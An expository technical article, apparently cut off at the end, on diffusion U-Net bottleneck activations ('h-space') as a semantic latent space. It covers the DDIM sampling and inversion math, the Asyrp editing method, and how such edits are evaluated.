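# Bottleneck activations of diffusion U-Nets as semantic latent spaces: sparse autoencoders and Riemannian geometry

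## How a diffusion U-Net makes an image

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in many small steps. For several years the network that removed the noise was usually a U-Net, which shrinks its input to a coarse grid of features and then expands the grid to full size, with shortcuts between matching levels. The coarsest layer, in the middle, is called the bottleneck. In *Diffusion Models already have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) found that shifting this layer's activations (the numbers it computes for a given input) changes what the picture shows. They named the space of those activations h-space. Other researchers have since searched h-space for meaningful directions, used it to measure distances, and decomposed its activations with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rebuild activations as a sum of a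 few learned vectors.

People who run an image generator can normally check the prompt and the resulting picture. If the numbers computed in between had a readable meaning, they could also inspect the generator itself for bias or unwanted content, and perhaps correct it there. In *SCALEX*, Zeng, Chen and Wong (2025) tried this inspection on the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.5. They recorded the bottleneck activations for prompts such as "a doctor", "a male doctor" and "a female doctor", then used cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors) to test whether the activations for the neutral prompt were closer to those for the male or the female version. For pilots, the neutral prompt was closer to the male one by 0.047, and only 1.67% of the pictures made from the neutral prompt showed women. For teachers, the difference was practically zero, and 58.33% of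 the pictures showed women.

The match is looser in the middle of their list. "Doctor" leans further towards the male side than "chef" (0.0170 against 0.0138), yet 45% of the generated doctors were female and only 11.67% of the chefs. All the percentages are multiples of 1/60, so there were probably only 60 pictures per profession. Zeng and colleagues also had to alter the model, because activations from ordinary generation were too noisy and depended too much on the step. They added a small set of weights that lets the network generate a finished picture in a single step, and read the bottleneck during that step.

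Li, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, generated pictures from the prompt "a photo of a female face". They then trained a vector, added at the bottleneck, so that the frozen model could reconstruct those pictures from the prompt "a photo of a face". To lower the reconstruction error, the vector had to supply the missing information, "female". Adding a male or a female vector with equal probability balances the genders shown for a prompt like "doctor", and a vector learned in a similar way from non-sexual pictures suppresses nudity. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*, detect unsafe requests in the first steps of generation by comparing the network's response with and without the prompt, which cuts the generation time of intercepted requests by more than 60%.

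### Adding noise and removing it

Take a clean image $x_0$, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and an array $n$ of the same shape filled with independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The noisy image at timestep $t$ is a weighted sum of the two:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,n$$

The number $\alpha_t$ falls from 1 at $t=0$ to nearly 0 at the last timestep $T$. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020), which made diffusion models competitive with other generators, used $T=1000$. With its schedule, the weights on image and noise work out to about 0.72 and 0.69 at $t=250$, and 0.28 and 0.96 at $t=500$. At $t=1000$ the image's weight is 0.006, so $x_T$ is effectively noise.

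To train the network, Ho and colleagues picked an image, a timestep and some noise at random, and computed $x_t$. The network received $x_t$ and $t$ and had to output an estimate $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$ of the noise. The loss was the squared difference between the estimate and the noise actually added:

$$\lVert n - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2$$

This objective has no term for smiles, age or any other attribute, so any structure in the bottleneck is a by-product of learning to remove noise.

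Generation runs the other way, from $x_T$ down to $x_0$. Ho and colleagues observed that large-scale features appear first and details last. In one experiment on faces, they ran generation partway, then finished it several times from the same noisy image, with fresh random noise in the remaining steps. The finished faces differed greatly when they branched at $t=1000$, but shared gender, hair colour, eyewear, pose and expression when they branched later. They concluded that a noisy image such as $x_{750}$ already encodes these attributes. By the schedule above, the picture's weight in $x_{750}$ is about 0.06, far too little for a person to see a face in it.

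### The DDIM step and its reversal

The sampler of Ho and colleagues adds a little fresh noise at every step, so one starting point can lead to many pictures. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, showed that the same trained network can also be used with DDIM, a sampler that adds no fresh noise. Most experiments on h-space use DDIM or a close variant.

The idea is to solve the noising formula for $x_0$, with the network's estimate standing in for the unknown noise. The result is the predicted clean image:

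$$P_t = \frac{x_t-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

Early in generation $P_t$ is a blurry guess, so the sampler does not stop there. It puts most of the noise back, at the slightly lower level that belongs to timestep $t-1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t + D_t, \qquad D_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

$D_t$ is the part that points back towards $x_t$. If the network's estimate were exactly right, $x_{t-1}$ would be the noisy image that the noising formula gives for timestep $t-1$.

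When the noise estimate is slightly off, the resulting errors in the two parts partly cancel. Suppose a pixel has a clean value of 0.5 and noise of 1.0, with $\alpha_t=0.36$ and $\alpha_{t-1}=0.64$ (a much bigger step than real samplers take, but one with easy square roots). Then $x_t = 0.6\times0.5+0.8\times1.0=1.1$. If the network estimates the noise as 0.9, the predicted clean value $P_t$ is $(1.1-0.72)/0.6\approx0.63$, which is too high, and $D_t$ is $0.6\times0.9=0.54$, which is too low. Their weighted sum is about 1.05, where a perfect estimate would have given 1.00. This cancellation matters for editing because changing the network's output changes both $P_t$ and $D_t$ unless the editing method separates them.

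The predicted clean image $P_t$ is also far more sensitive to the noise estimate at some timesteps than at others. A change in the noise estimate changes $P_t$ by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t}$ times as much. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, this factor is about 3.4 at $t=500$ and about 17 at $t=750$.

The general formula has a third term, $\sigma_t z_t$, where $z_t$ is fresh noise and $\sigma_t$ its strength, and the factor in $D_t$ shrinks to $\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}$ to compensate. DDIM sets $\sigma_t=0$, which removes the randomness from the steps, so the starting noise $x_T$ alone determines the final image. The sampler can also skip timesteps. Song and colleagues used between 20 and 100 steps to produce images comparable to those from a 1000-step run.

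Because each step is deterministic, one can try to run it backwards and ask which starting noise would have produced a given photograph. This is DDIM inversion. It climbs from the clean image towards $T$ by

$$x_{t+1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t+1}}\,P_t + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t+1}}\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

The inversion formula is approximate. An exact reversal would need the network's estimate at $x_{t+1}$, which hasn't been computed yet, so inversion uses the estimate at $x_t$ and assumes the two are close. They are closer when the process is split into more, smaller steps. Song and colleagues inverted and regenerated the test images of CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pictures. With 10 steps each way, the mean squared error was 0.014 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, a typical error of about 12% of the range per value. With 100 steps it was 0.0009, and with 1000 it was 0.0001, a typical error of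 about 1% of the range. Inversion lets researchers test an edit on a real photograph instead of a face the model generated.

### One image through the U-Net

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues, 2023) uses a face model that Google released. The model has the architecture of Ho and colleagues and was trained on photographs of celebrities. Its input is a noisy image of 256 by 256 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, and its bottleneck is an 8 by 8 grid with 512 numbers per cell.

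Six resolutions lie on the way down, each half the side length of the one before. For the number of features per cell at each level, *Spatial-Frequency U-Net for Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) gives values for a variant of the same six-level design, which end at the same 512:

| Grid | Numbers per cell | Numbers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 128 | 8,388,608 |
| 128 × 128 | 128 | 2,097,152 |
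| 64 × 64 | 256 | 1,048,576 |
| 32 × 32 | 256 | 262,144 |
| 16 × 16 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 8 × 8 | 512 | 32,768 |

The first layer turns each pixel's three colour values into a longer list of features. At each level, the network applies two residual blocks, which are small stacks of convolutions whose output is added to their input, and then halves the grid's height and width. Each residual block also receives an encoding of the timestep, because removing a little noise is a different task from removing a lot. At 16 by 16, the network also uses self-attention, which gives each cell a weighted mixture of information from all the others. At 8 by 8, a middle block made of residual blocks and self-attention processes the grid again. Each cell in this grid corresponds to a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, but it also contains information from well outside the patch because of the convolutions and attention.

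The way up mirrors the way down. The grid's height and width double five times, and the final layer outputs three numbers per pixel, the estimate of the noise. Enlarging the 8 by 8 grid could not by itself restore the position of every eyelash, so the network also uses skip connections. In the usual layout, which *Denoising Diffusion Post-Processing for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2023) describes, these stack the features computed at the same resolution on the way down onto the current ones before each set of residual blocks. By the widths in the table, the top-level skip connection carries 8.4 million numbers, 256 times as many as the bottleneck holds.

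The noisy image $x_t$ affects the noise estimate through both the bottleneck and the skip connections. Haas and colleagues write the estimate as $\epsilon_\theta(x_t,h_t)$ to show both, where $h_t$ is the bottleneck activation at timestep $t$. The network computes $h_t$ from $x_t$, but overwriting $h_t$ leaves the features in the skip connections unchanged, so the upper half of the network has to combine the new bottleneck activation with the original skip features.

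At one timestep, $h_t$ has 32,768 numbers, a sixth of the 196,608 in the image. But each generation step produces a new $h_t$, and Haas and colleagues define an element of h-space as the full sequence. Over 50 steps, that sequence has 1.6 million numbers, about eight times as many as the image.

### What Stable Diffusion does differently

Stable Diffusion keeps the U-Net and changes what goes into it. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) recounts, its designers moved the network out of pixel space and into the space of a separately trained autoencoder, a pair of networks of which one compresses images and the other decompresses them. In the first versions of Stable Diffusion a picture of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers per cell, 48 times fewer numbers. Noising, denoising and inversion all happen to this compressed code, and the decoder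 turns it into pixels at the end. The formulas above carry over unchanged, with $x_t$ now a noisy code. (Practitioners often call the code "the latent", which invites confusion with h-space.)

In Stable Diffusion, the bottleneck is again an 8 by 8 grid, reached by halving 64 three times, but each cell holds 1,280 numbers. That makes 81,920 numbers in total, five times as many as in the code that enters the network. It is therefore hard to argue that the bottleneck must hold the gist of a picture because it has no room for more.

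Text enters the U-Net through cross-attention. A frozen text model turns the prompt into one vector per token, which is roughly a word or part of one. Each cell $i$ of the U-Net's grid produces a query vector $q_i$, and each token $j$ has a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The network scores every pair by the dot product $q_i\cdot k_j$, turns each cell's scores into positive weights that sum to 1, and adds the weighted sum of the values to the cell. A cell whose query matches the key for "beard" therefore receives mostly the value of the "beard" token. Stable Diffusion has cross-attention layers at several levels of its U-Net, including the middle, so $h_t$ depends on the prompt as well as on the noisy code. Many recent generators keep the compressed code and the text but replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, a stack of equal-width layers with no bottleneck.

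### The latent space that GANs had

The interest in a semantic latent space comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), an earlier family of image generators. A GAN produces a picture in a single pass from one random vector. It learns by competing with a second network that learns to distinguish its pictures from real ones. The random vectors form the latent space. In StyleGAN, the best-known GAN for faces, an early layer converts the random vector into a style vector of 512 numbers that controls the look of the whole image.

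In *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, Schaerf (2025) lists what people came to expect of a latent space. Every typical point should decode to a sensible picture, and nearby points to similar ones. Distances should follow perceived similarity, with mixtures lying in between. The point should determine most or all of the output. "Semantic" adds that a fixed direction should correspond to a nameable attribute. Haas and colleagues describe two ways researchers found such directions in GANs. One group labelled generated faces with a classifier, fitted a flat boundary between the vectors of, say, young and old faces, and moved along the perpendicular to that boundary. Another group took the directions in which the vectors vary most and looked at what each one changed in the image.

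Finding a GAN's vector for a real photograph requires a search, and the picture regenerated from that vector often differs visibly from the original. DDIM can reconstruct the photograph accurately from $x_T$, but $x_T$, unlike the GAN's vector, shows little sign of carrying meaning.

Reports differ on how semantically meaningful the starting noise is. Song and colleagues blended pairs of starting noises and reported that the pictures changed in a semantically meaningful way along the blend. In *Diffusion Autoencoders*, Preechakul, Chatthee and colleagues instead blended the noises obtained by inverting two real photographs of faces. The in-between pictures kept the general composition and background colours but resembled neither person. These findings are compatible because Song and colleagues used noise drawn at random, which need not behave like noise recovered from a photograph. The second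 result is the relevant one for editing photographs. Preechakul and colleagues suggest that $x_T$ perhaps retains a linear trace of the original pixels. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the pixels' weight at $T$ is only 0.006 under the schedule of Ho and colleagues.

Two further observations support this. Schaerf perturbed the starting noise $x_T$ and found that small changes soon lead to an entirely different picture and that the noise mainly affects composition. Haas and colleagues computed a smile direction by averaging the difference between smiling and non-smiling examples. They needed only a few labelled examples at the bottleneck, but more than 200 in $x_T$ for a similar effect. They judged the results by eye, but the gap is wide enough that the comparison does not depend on fine judgement.

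Preechakul and colleagues responded by training a new model with a separate encoder, which gives the U-Net a 512-number summary of the image. When they held the summary fixed and drew a new $x_T$, only details such as strands of hair and skin texture changed. Simple classifiers given the summary also recognised 40 facial attributes somewhat better than classifiers given StyleGAN's inverted vectors (0.925 against 0.891, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). In contrast, h-space needs no new training, because every diffusion U-Net already has a bottleneck. It is still an odd latent space by GAN standards, because it consists of 64 vectors on a grid instead of one vector, it changes at every timestep, and much of the information about the picture bypasses it.

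### Scoring an edit

Two automatic scores recur in the experiments. One is CLIP similarity. CLIP is a pair of networks, one for images and one for text, that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures so that an image and its caption land near each other in a shared vector space. CLIP similarity is the cosine of the angle between an image's vector and a text's vector. Researchers use it to test whether a face matches "a smiling person" better after an edit, or as a makeshift classifier that assigns an image to whichever of two descriptions fits better. Zeng and colleagues used it as a classifier to count the women in their generated images of pilots.

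LPIPS measures how different two images look. It runs both through a network trained to recognise objects, normalises the activations at several layers, and adds up their squared differences, using weights fitted to people's judgements of similarity. Identical images score zero. Shifting an image by one pixel barely changes its LPIPS distance from the original, but produces a large difference in a pixel-by-pixel comparison. A good edit should raise the CLIP similarity to the target description while keeping the LPIPS distance from the original small. Neither score depends on the generator's design, and *What Concepts Lie Within?* (2026) reports both for diffusion transformers.

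However, CLIP's space has its own geometry. *ELROND* (2026) traces 700 straight paths between pairs of concepts in a diffusion model's text input and maps the resulting images into CLIP's space. There the paths are strongly curved, and equal steps in the text input become unequal. So although a rise in CLIP similarity is decent evidence that an attribute appeared, it is a poor measure of how far the generator's activations moved.

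### Jacobians and singular vectors

Labels and CLIP scores both bring in meaning from outside the generator. Another group of methods instead uses the Jacobian to find which small changes to the activations affect the output most.

Take a function with two inputs and two outputs. Its Jacobian at a given point is the two-by-two table of slopes, where the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which output $i$ changes as input $j$ changes. Suppose it is

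$$J=\begin{pmatrix}1.05 & 0.95\\ 0.95 & 1.05\end{pmatrix}$$

The four entries are nearly equal, so each input alone has about the same effect, but the effect of changing both depends on the direction of the change. Moving both inputs together, by $(1,1)$, moves the output by $(2,2)$, twice as far. Moving them in opposite directions, by $(1,-1)$, moves the output by $(0.1,-0.1)$, a tenth as far. (The Jacobian describes small steps, so these stand for scaled-down versions.) A circle of small input changes therefore becomes a thin ellipse of output changes, 20 times as long as it is wide.

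These two directions, scaled to length 1, are the singular vectors of $J$, and the stretching factors 2 and 0.1 are its singular values. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, written $J=U\Sigma V^{\mathsf T}$. The columns of $V$ are perpendicular input directions, the columns of $U$ are the matching output directions, and $\Sigma$ holds the stretching factors in descending order. In the example, the input and output directions are the same because the matrix is symmetric. They cannot be the same for a network, because an input direction is a pattern of bottleneck activations and its output direction is a pattern of pixels.

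The Jacobian $J$ of the face model's noise estimate with respect to $h_t$ has 196,608 rows and 32,768 columns, or 6.4 billion entries. Haas and colleagues avoid storing it by using power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by $J$ and then by its transpose $J^{\mathsf T}$. Standard software can compute both products for a network without storing the matrix. In the example, starting from $(1,0)$, an equal mixture of $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, one round multiplies the $(1,1)$ part by $2^2=4$ and the $(1,-1)$ part by $0.1^2=0.01$. The result is $(2.005, 1.995)$, which points almost exactly along $(1,1)$, the direction of strongest stretch.

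The result holds only near one activation at one timestep, and the Jacobian is different for another face. A large singular value marks a direction in which a small step changes the output a lot, but the change is not necessarily meaningful. Someone has to look at the images to find out whether it is a smile, a turned head or a smear.

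## Editing images by shifting the bottleneck

Kwon and colleagues wanted to edit photographs with pretrained diffusion models without changing the models' weights. The simplest way is to invert a photograph to its starting noise $x_T$ and adjust that noise until the picture fits a description, but this tends to distort the picture or change the wrong thing. DiffusionCLIP, their baseline, fine-tunes the whole network instead, so every attribute needs its own copy of the model. Their method, the asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp), keeps the model frozen and adds a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activations while the image forms. "Asymmetric" refers to a change they made to the DDIM step to avoid a cancellation.

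### Why a shifted noise estimate nearly cancels

Suppose someone adds a shift $\Delta\epsilon$ to the network's noise estimate at timestep $t$. The estimate enters the DDIM step through both the predicted clean image $P_t$ and the term $D_t$, so the next noisy image changes by

$$\Delta x_{t-1} = \left(-\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}\right)\Delta\epsilon$$

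The first term comes from $P_t$ and is negative because a larger noise estimate subtracts more from the image. The second comes from $D_t$. With $\alpha_t=0.50$ and $\alpha_{t-1}=0.51$, the first term is −0.714 and the second is +0.700. Their sum is −0.014, so about 2% of the change from $P_t$ remains.

The cancellation is closer to exact when the steps are smaller. Under the schedule of Ho and colleagues, the remainder at $\alpha_t=0.50$ is about 0.004 in a 1000-step run and 0.09 in a 40-step run. Kwon and colleagues call the remaining change negligible and support this with an example where adding random noise to the estimate in both places produced a picture that looked the same as the unedited one.

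However, the unshifted noise estimate acts on the image through exactly the same coefficient. Collecting the terms of the DDIM step gives, for these values,

$$x_{t-1} \approx 1.010\,x_t - 0.014\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)$$

DDIM builds every image from contributions of this size. An edit with a small effect per step can therefore still work, because shifts in the same direction at every step can add up. Random noise is a poor test because the remaining steps are meant to remove it.

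### Shifting only the predicted clean image

Asyrp applies the shift in $P_t$ and leaves $D_t$ alone:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\alpha_{t-1}}\,P_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)\big) + D_t\big(\epsilon_\theta(x_t)\big)$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta(x_t\,|\,\Delta h_t)$ is the U-Net's noise estimate with $\Delta h_t$ added to its bottleneck activations. In the example above, the full −0.714 now reaches $x_{t-1}$, about 50 times as much as before. This requires a second pass through the U-Net at every step, because $D_t$ uses an estimate made with the original bottleneck activations.

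Haas and colleagues later dropped the asymmetry by adding the shift to $h_t$ once and using the resulting estimate in both parts of the step, which needs only one pass. The edits still worked. Asyrp changed the picture more for the same shift, but the two methods gave very similar pictures after they rescaled the shift. Their evidence is a set of example faces, without scores. Most of their pictures come from a sampler that adds fresh noise at every step, which weakens the cancellation. With the same values of $\alpha$, the coefficient of $D_t$ falls from 0.700 to 0.686 and the remainder doubles to 0.028. Still, the asymmetry seems to amplify the edit, which a larger shift can do instead, and the cancellation theorem does not show that editing requires asymmetry.

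### Learning a shift from two phrases

To find a shift for smiling, Kwon and colleagues start from two phrases, "face" and "smiling face". The difference between their CLIP vectors, $\Delta T$, stands for the wanted change. Likewise, $\Delta I$ is the difference between the CLIP vectors of the predicted clean image with and without the shift. The loss is

$$\lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\left(1-\frac{\Delta I\cdot\Delta T}{\lVert\Delta I\rVert\,\lVert\Delta T\rVert}\right)+\lambda_{\text{recon}}\left|P_t^{\text{edit}}-P_t^{\text{source}}\right|$$

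The first term is zero when the picture has moved in the same direction as the text in CLIP's space. Comparing these two changes, instead of comparing the edited picture with the words "smiling face", helps to prevent all faces from converging on one typical smile. The second term penalises changes to the pixels. Its weight is three times the CLIP similarity of the two phrases. This gives 2.7 for adding a smile but only 1.3 for turning a photo into a Frida Kahlo self-portrait, an edit that has to change the picture much more.

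They found that optimising a separate $\Delta h_t$ for each timestep was slow and sensitive to the learning rate, so they trained a small network $f_t$ that takes the current $h_t$ and the timestep and outputs the shift. It has two layers of 1 by 1 convolutions, so it applies the same weights to each cell of the bottleneck grid separately. With 512 features per cell, the two layers hold about half a million weights. Training used 1,000 images and 40 generation steps, and took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards. They computed the loss on $P_t$ at each step, so they never had to trace gradients back through a whole generation. For the final pictures they ran 1,000 steps and multiplied each shift by 40/1000, which keeps the total shift the same.

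### Choosing the timesteps

Large-scale features form early, so Asyrp applies the shift only from $T$ down to a timestep $t_{\text{edit}}$. To choose it, Kwon and colleagues define the editing strength of that interval as the fall in LPIPS distance between the original photograph $x$ and the predicted clean image:

$$\xi_t = \text{LPIPS}(x,P_T)-\text{LPIPS}(x,P_t)$$

A longer interval allows larger changes. They use the shortest interval that is long enough for the edit, ending it where $\text{LPIPS}(x,P_t)$ has fallen to about 0.33, because by then $P_t$ shows nearly all the visual attributes of the photograph. For more drastic edits, they lower this threshold by multiplying it by the CLIP similarity of the two phrases, which lengthens the interval. On faces, this rule ends the smile edit at $t=513$, the Pixar-style edit at 446 and the Frida Kahlo edit at 321.

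From $t_{\text{edit}}$ onwards, sampling uses ordinary DDIM. This leaves some fine grain in the picture, so for the last stretch the method adds the fresh noise $\sigma_t z_t$ from the general sampling formula, which improves the details. The last stretch begins when the quality deficiency, defined as the LPIPS distance between the photograph and the noisy image $x_t$, drops to 1.2. For faces, this happens at $t=167$.

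They chose both thresholds by trial and error. The first matters more, because a short editing interval left the smile too weak and a long one degraded the picture. The second had little effect unless they set it very high.

### The four claimed properties

The claim that h-space is a semantic latent space rests on four properties, with the noise estimate as the control. Kwon and colleagues also trained shifts $\Delta\epsilon$ directly on the noise estimate, using the same loss and the same asymmetric step. These shifts produced the attribute too, but otherwise behaved differently from shifts in h-space.

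The first property is homogeneity, meaning that one shift has the same effect on different images. A smile shift was optimised for a single face, without the network $f_t$, and then added to other faces. Shifting the bottleneck made those people smile, while shifting the noise estimate distorted their faces. Although $f_t$ can tailor the shift to each face, replacing its output with the average over 20 images gave nearly the same edits.

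Homogeneity was weaker outside narrow datasets. In a model trained on ImageNet, which covers a thousand kinds of object, a single orange, a pile of oranges and a cut orange had different representations in h-space. Learning an edit such as orange to apple therefore required gathering similar pictures first.

In a test of linearity, multiplying a smile shift by different factors made the smile grow or shrink accordingly. Negative factors removed the smile, although $f_t$ had never been trained on that direction. Adding the shifts for "young", "sad" and "Neanderthal" gave a face with all three attributes.

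However, a shift can also change attributes other than its target. In *CASL*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) scaled the Asyrp smile shift from −2 to 2 and saw changes in identity, hairstyle and gender along with the smile. To measure entanglement, they used facial-attribute classifiers and divided the change in the target attribute's score by the average change in the others. The ratio was 3.2 for smiling but 0.94 for "big nose", which means the nose score changed slightly less than the average unrelated attribute. A face-recognition network gave a similarity of 0.94 between original faces and their unedited reconstructions, but only 0.24 after the smile edit. He, Xiong and colleagues were promoting a rival method and designed the ratio themselves, but the drop in identity similarity does not depend on that ratio.

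The third property is robustness. Kwon and colleagues added random vectors of the same length as the smile shift to the bottleneck activations, and the faces changed only a little and stayed realistic. Vectors three times as long changed the faces in various visible ways, but they still looked realistic. Adding random vectors to the noise estimate, with the same length as its corresponding shift, distorted the picture severely. However, Haas and colleagues found that random bottleneck directions barely changed the image at the scale used for their meaningful directions and quickly degraded it at larger scales. Robustness is the weakest evidence that the space is organised by meaning, because the skip connections still carry the original picture past the bottleneck and may be what keeps the result realistic.

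The last property is consistency across timesteps. Kwon and colleagues averaged the smile shift over images and then over all edited timesteps, and added this single vector at each step. The results were again similar, with occasional small differences in the hair. The shift at each timestep moved further from the overall average as generation went on. Edits towards styles missing from the training data, which continue to later timesteps, were less consistent.

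Kwon and colleagues' evidence for the four properties is mostly example pictures. They also measured how much images degrade as stronger noise is added in h-space and in the noise estimate, and how far the shift at each timestep is from the overall average. The example pictures show a large contrast between h-space and the noise estimate, but the paper does not report how often a shift failed to carry over to a new face.

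### Why the eighth layer

Kwon and colleagues expected the bottleneck to work best because it has the smallest grid, no skip connection feeds directly into it, and it comes just before the U-Net starts to expand the image. To check, they trained $f_t$ on each layer of the U-Net in turn, tuning the loss weights each time.

The bottleneck is layer 8 in the paper's numbering. Shifts at layers 1 to 6 hardly changed the picture. Shifts at layers 7 and 9 gave the desired edit, but good loss weights were hard to find. Shifts beyond layer 9 caused severe artefacts.

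This comparison, judged by eye on training images, shows which layer is easiest to edit with a small network and a CLIP loss. It does not measure how much each layer encodes about a face. $f_t$ may also favour coarse layers because it processes each cell separately. A mouth covers one or two cells of an 8 by 8 grid but many cells of a finer one. Later comparisons of layers use other measures.

### How good the edits were

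The main experiments cover five datasets (celebrity faces, dogs, churches, bedrooms and painted portraits) and three U-Net designs. Asyrp made dogs smile and turned churches into factories and department stores. It seldom changed a picture's overall style or the objects around the main subject.

Eighty people compared Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP on 40 sets of images. The table gives the share of choices that went to Asyrp.

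| Edits | Image quality | Natural attribute change | Diversity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces: smiling, sad | 98.4% | 88.1% | – | 94.9% |
| Faces: Pixar, Neanderthal | 71.6% | 59.8% | – | 63.1% |
| Churches: department store, ancient, wooden | 73.2% | 71.8% | 87.5% | 76.8% |

Asyrp beats DiffusionCLIP by the widest margin on smiling and sad faces. DiffusionCLIP had no released models for these two edits, so Kwon and colleagues trained the DiffusionCLIP models themselves. Asyrp also wins on the church and unusual-face edits, by a smaller margin, and this comparison is fairer because it uses the official DiffusionCLIP models.

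The automatic scores are mixed. Asyrp scored higher than DiffusionCLIP for every attribute on the agreement between image change and text change in CLIP's space, for example 0.921 against 0.813 for smiling. But Asyrp is trained to maximise this agreement, so the score is weak evidence of how people would judge the edits. DiffusionCLIP did better on all the face edits on segmentation consistency, which measures whether regions such as hair and skin stay in place (91.4% against 89.0% for smiling, and 89.9% against 76.5% for Pixar). Kwon and colleagues reply that a Pixar face should have a different shape. That is a fair explanation for Pixar, but it is less convincing for a tan, where DiffusionCLIP also led, by 92.9% to 85.7%.

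### What CLIP supervision leaves open

A successful edit is not in itself evidence that h-space is organised by meaning. An optimiser that can adjust thousands of numbers inside a network will often find a change that makes a face smile, even if those numbers have no orderly relation to smiles. For example, optimising shifts of the noise estimate with the same loss also produced the attribute, although that space has none of the four properties.

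Better evidence is that a shift optimised on one face also works on another, and that a reversed shift removes a smile, because the loss required neither effect. These results show that h-space contains some directions with a stable meaning. They do not show that such directions are common, or that one could find them without knowing what to look for, because CLIP and the two phrases determine the direction in advance.

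An experiment without CLIP suggests how much the supervision contributes. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) used nearly the same small network to produce a set of shifts. They trained a second network to identify each shift and its strength from the pictures before and after it, which should reward shifts with clearly different effects. On a model of handwritten digits, with only a penalty on pixel changes as a constraint, the system met this objective by turning all digits into fixed, meaningless patterns that were easy to tell apart. Finding interpretable directions required adding a discriminator, a network that learns to detect unrealistic pictures.

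Destructive directions therefore exist in h-space too, at least in that small model, and an optimiser easily finds them when nothing penalises them. Kwon and colleagues list preserved image quality as a property of the space, but their CLIP and pixel losses probably account for some of it. The directions that Haas and colleagues found without CLIP test more directly whether the space has a semantic structure of its own.

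### Other goals for the same shift

The shift can also be learned from example images instead of a pair of phrases. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use Asyrp's update in Stable Diffusion 1.4 to imitate an artist's style. They train a small network like $f_t$ on 500 to 1,800 works by one artist, using the standard diffusion loss, the error in predicting the added noise. The prompt is always "A painting", so the network has to supply whatever distinguishes this artist's paintings from paintings in general.

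For Van Gogh, the pictures were closer to his real works than those of plain Stable Diffusion, with an FID of 9.5 against 12.0 (FID compares the statistics of two sets of images, and lower means more alike). Textual Inversion, which learns a new word for the style, scored better still, at 7.7, but its pictures were less varied. The result suggests that Asyrp's difficulty with overall style came at least partly from its training and not from the bottleneck. Lee and colleagues do use CLIP during generation, to keep the content of the original photograph.

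*FLUID* (Park, Shaheryar and colleagues, 2025) changes who a person appears to be and keeps everything else, reversing the usual aim of face editing. It optimises a new shift for each photograph using three losses. The first increases the difference from the original face, as measured by a face-recognition network, the second holds 40 attributes such as age and gender steady, and the third protects the area outside the face. In a test, 25 students recognised 38% of these pictures as altered, the lowest rate among the methods compared. The method is useful for privacy, but because each photograph gets its own shift, it does not show that h-space has a common direction for identity.

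Park and colleagues also tested whether adding a vector is the right way to shift $h_t$. Addition usually changes the length of the activation vector. For example, a shift perpendicular to $h_t$ and half as long increases the length by 12%. They compared addition with a rotation that keeps the length fixed. On celebrity faces, addition changed identity more (0.845 against 0.802, where 0 means the same identity), and rotation preserved gender more often (90.7% against 88.3%). Addition did slightly better on their combined score (0.842 against 0.835), but they recommend rotation because it produces more realistic faces.

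Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *GeoNaviDiff*, make a stronger case against addition. They cite experiments by Jeong, Kwon and Uh in which the length of the bottleneck activation was correlated with that of the skip features, and disrupting this correlation caused visible artefacts. Their method transfers edits from StyleGAN to h-space as rotations, which keep the activation's length fixed. It reached an FID of 26.8 on faces, against 53.9 for Asyrp, and 18.9 against 28.5 on cars. But it also changes how the network learns the shifts, computes each shift from a parallel unedited run and recalibrates the noisy image afterwards, so the improvement cannot be credited to the fixed length alone.

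## What passes through the bottleneck and what goes around it

The U-Net is trained only to estimate noise accurately, which does not explain why shifting the activations in its middle layer can add a smile. One possible explanation is that the bottleneck is too small to hold more than the gist of a picture. Another is that its coarse grid averages out the noise. A third is that the skip connections carry the fine detail, so the bottleneck can represent the picture as a whole.

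### Fewer cells, but not always fewer numbers

In an ordinary autoencoder, everything the second half receives has to pass through the narrowest layer, so training fills that layer with whatever matters most. A diffusion U-Net is under less pressure because its skip connections can carry whatever the bottleneck leaves out. Its bottleneck need not be small, either:

| | Face model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
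|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the input | 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 | 64 × 64 × 4 = 16,384 |
| Numbers in the bottleneck | 8 × 8 × 512 = 32,768 | 8 × 8 × 1,280 = 81,920 |
| Input patch per bottleneck cell | 32 × 32 pixels | 8 × 8 code positions |
| Numbers in that patch | 3,072 | 256 |
| Numbers in the cell | 512 | 1,280 |

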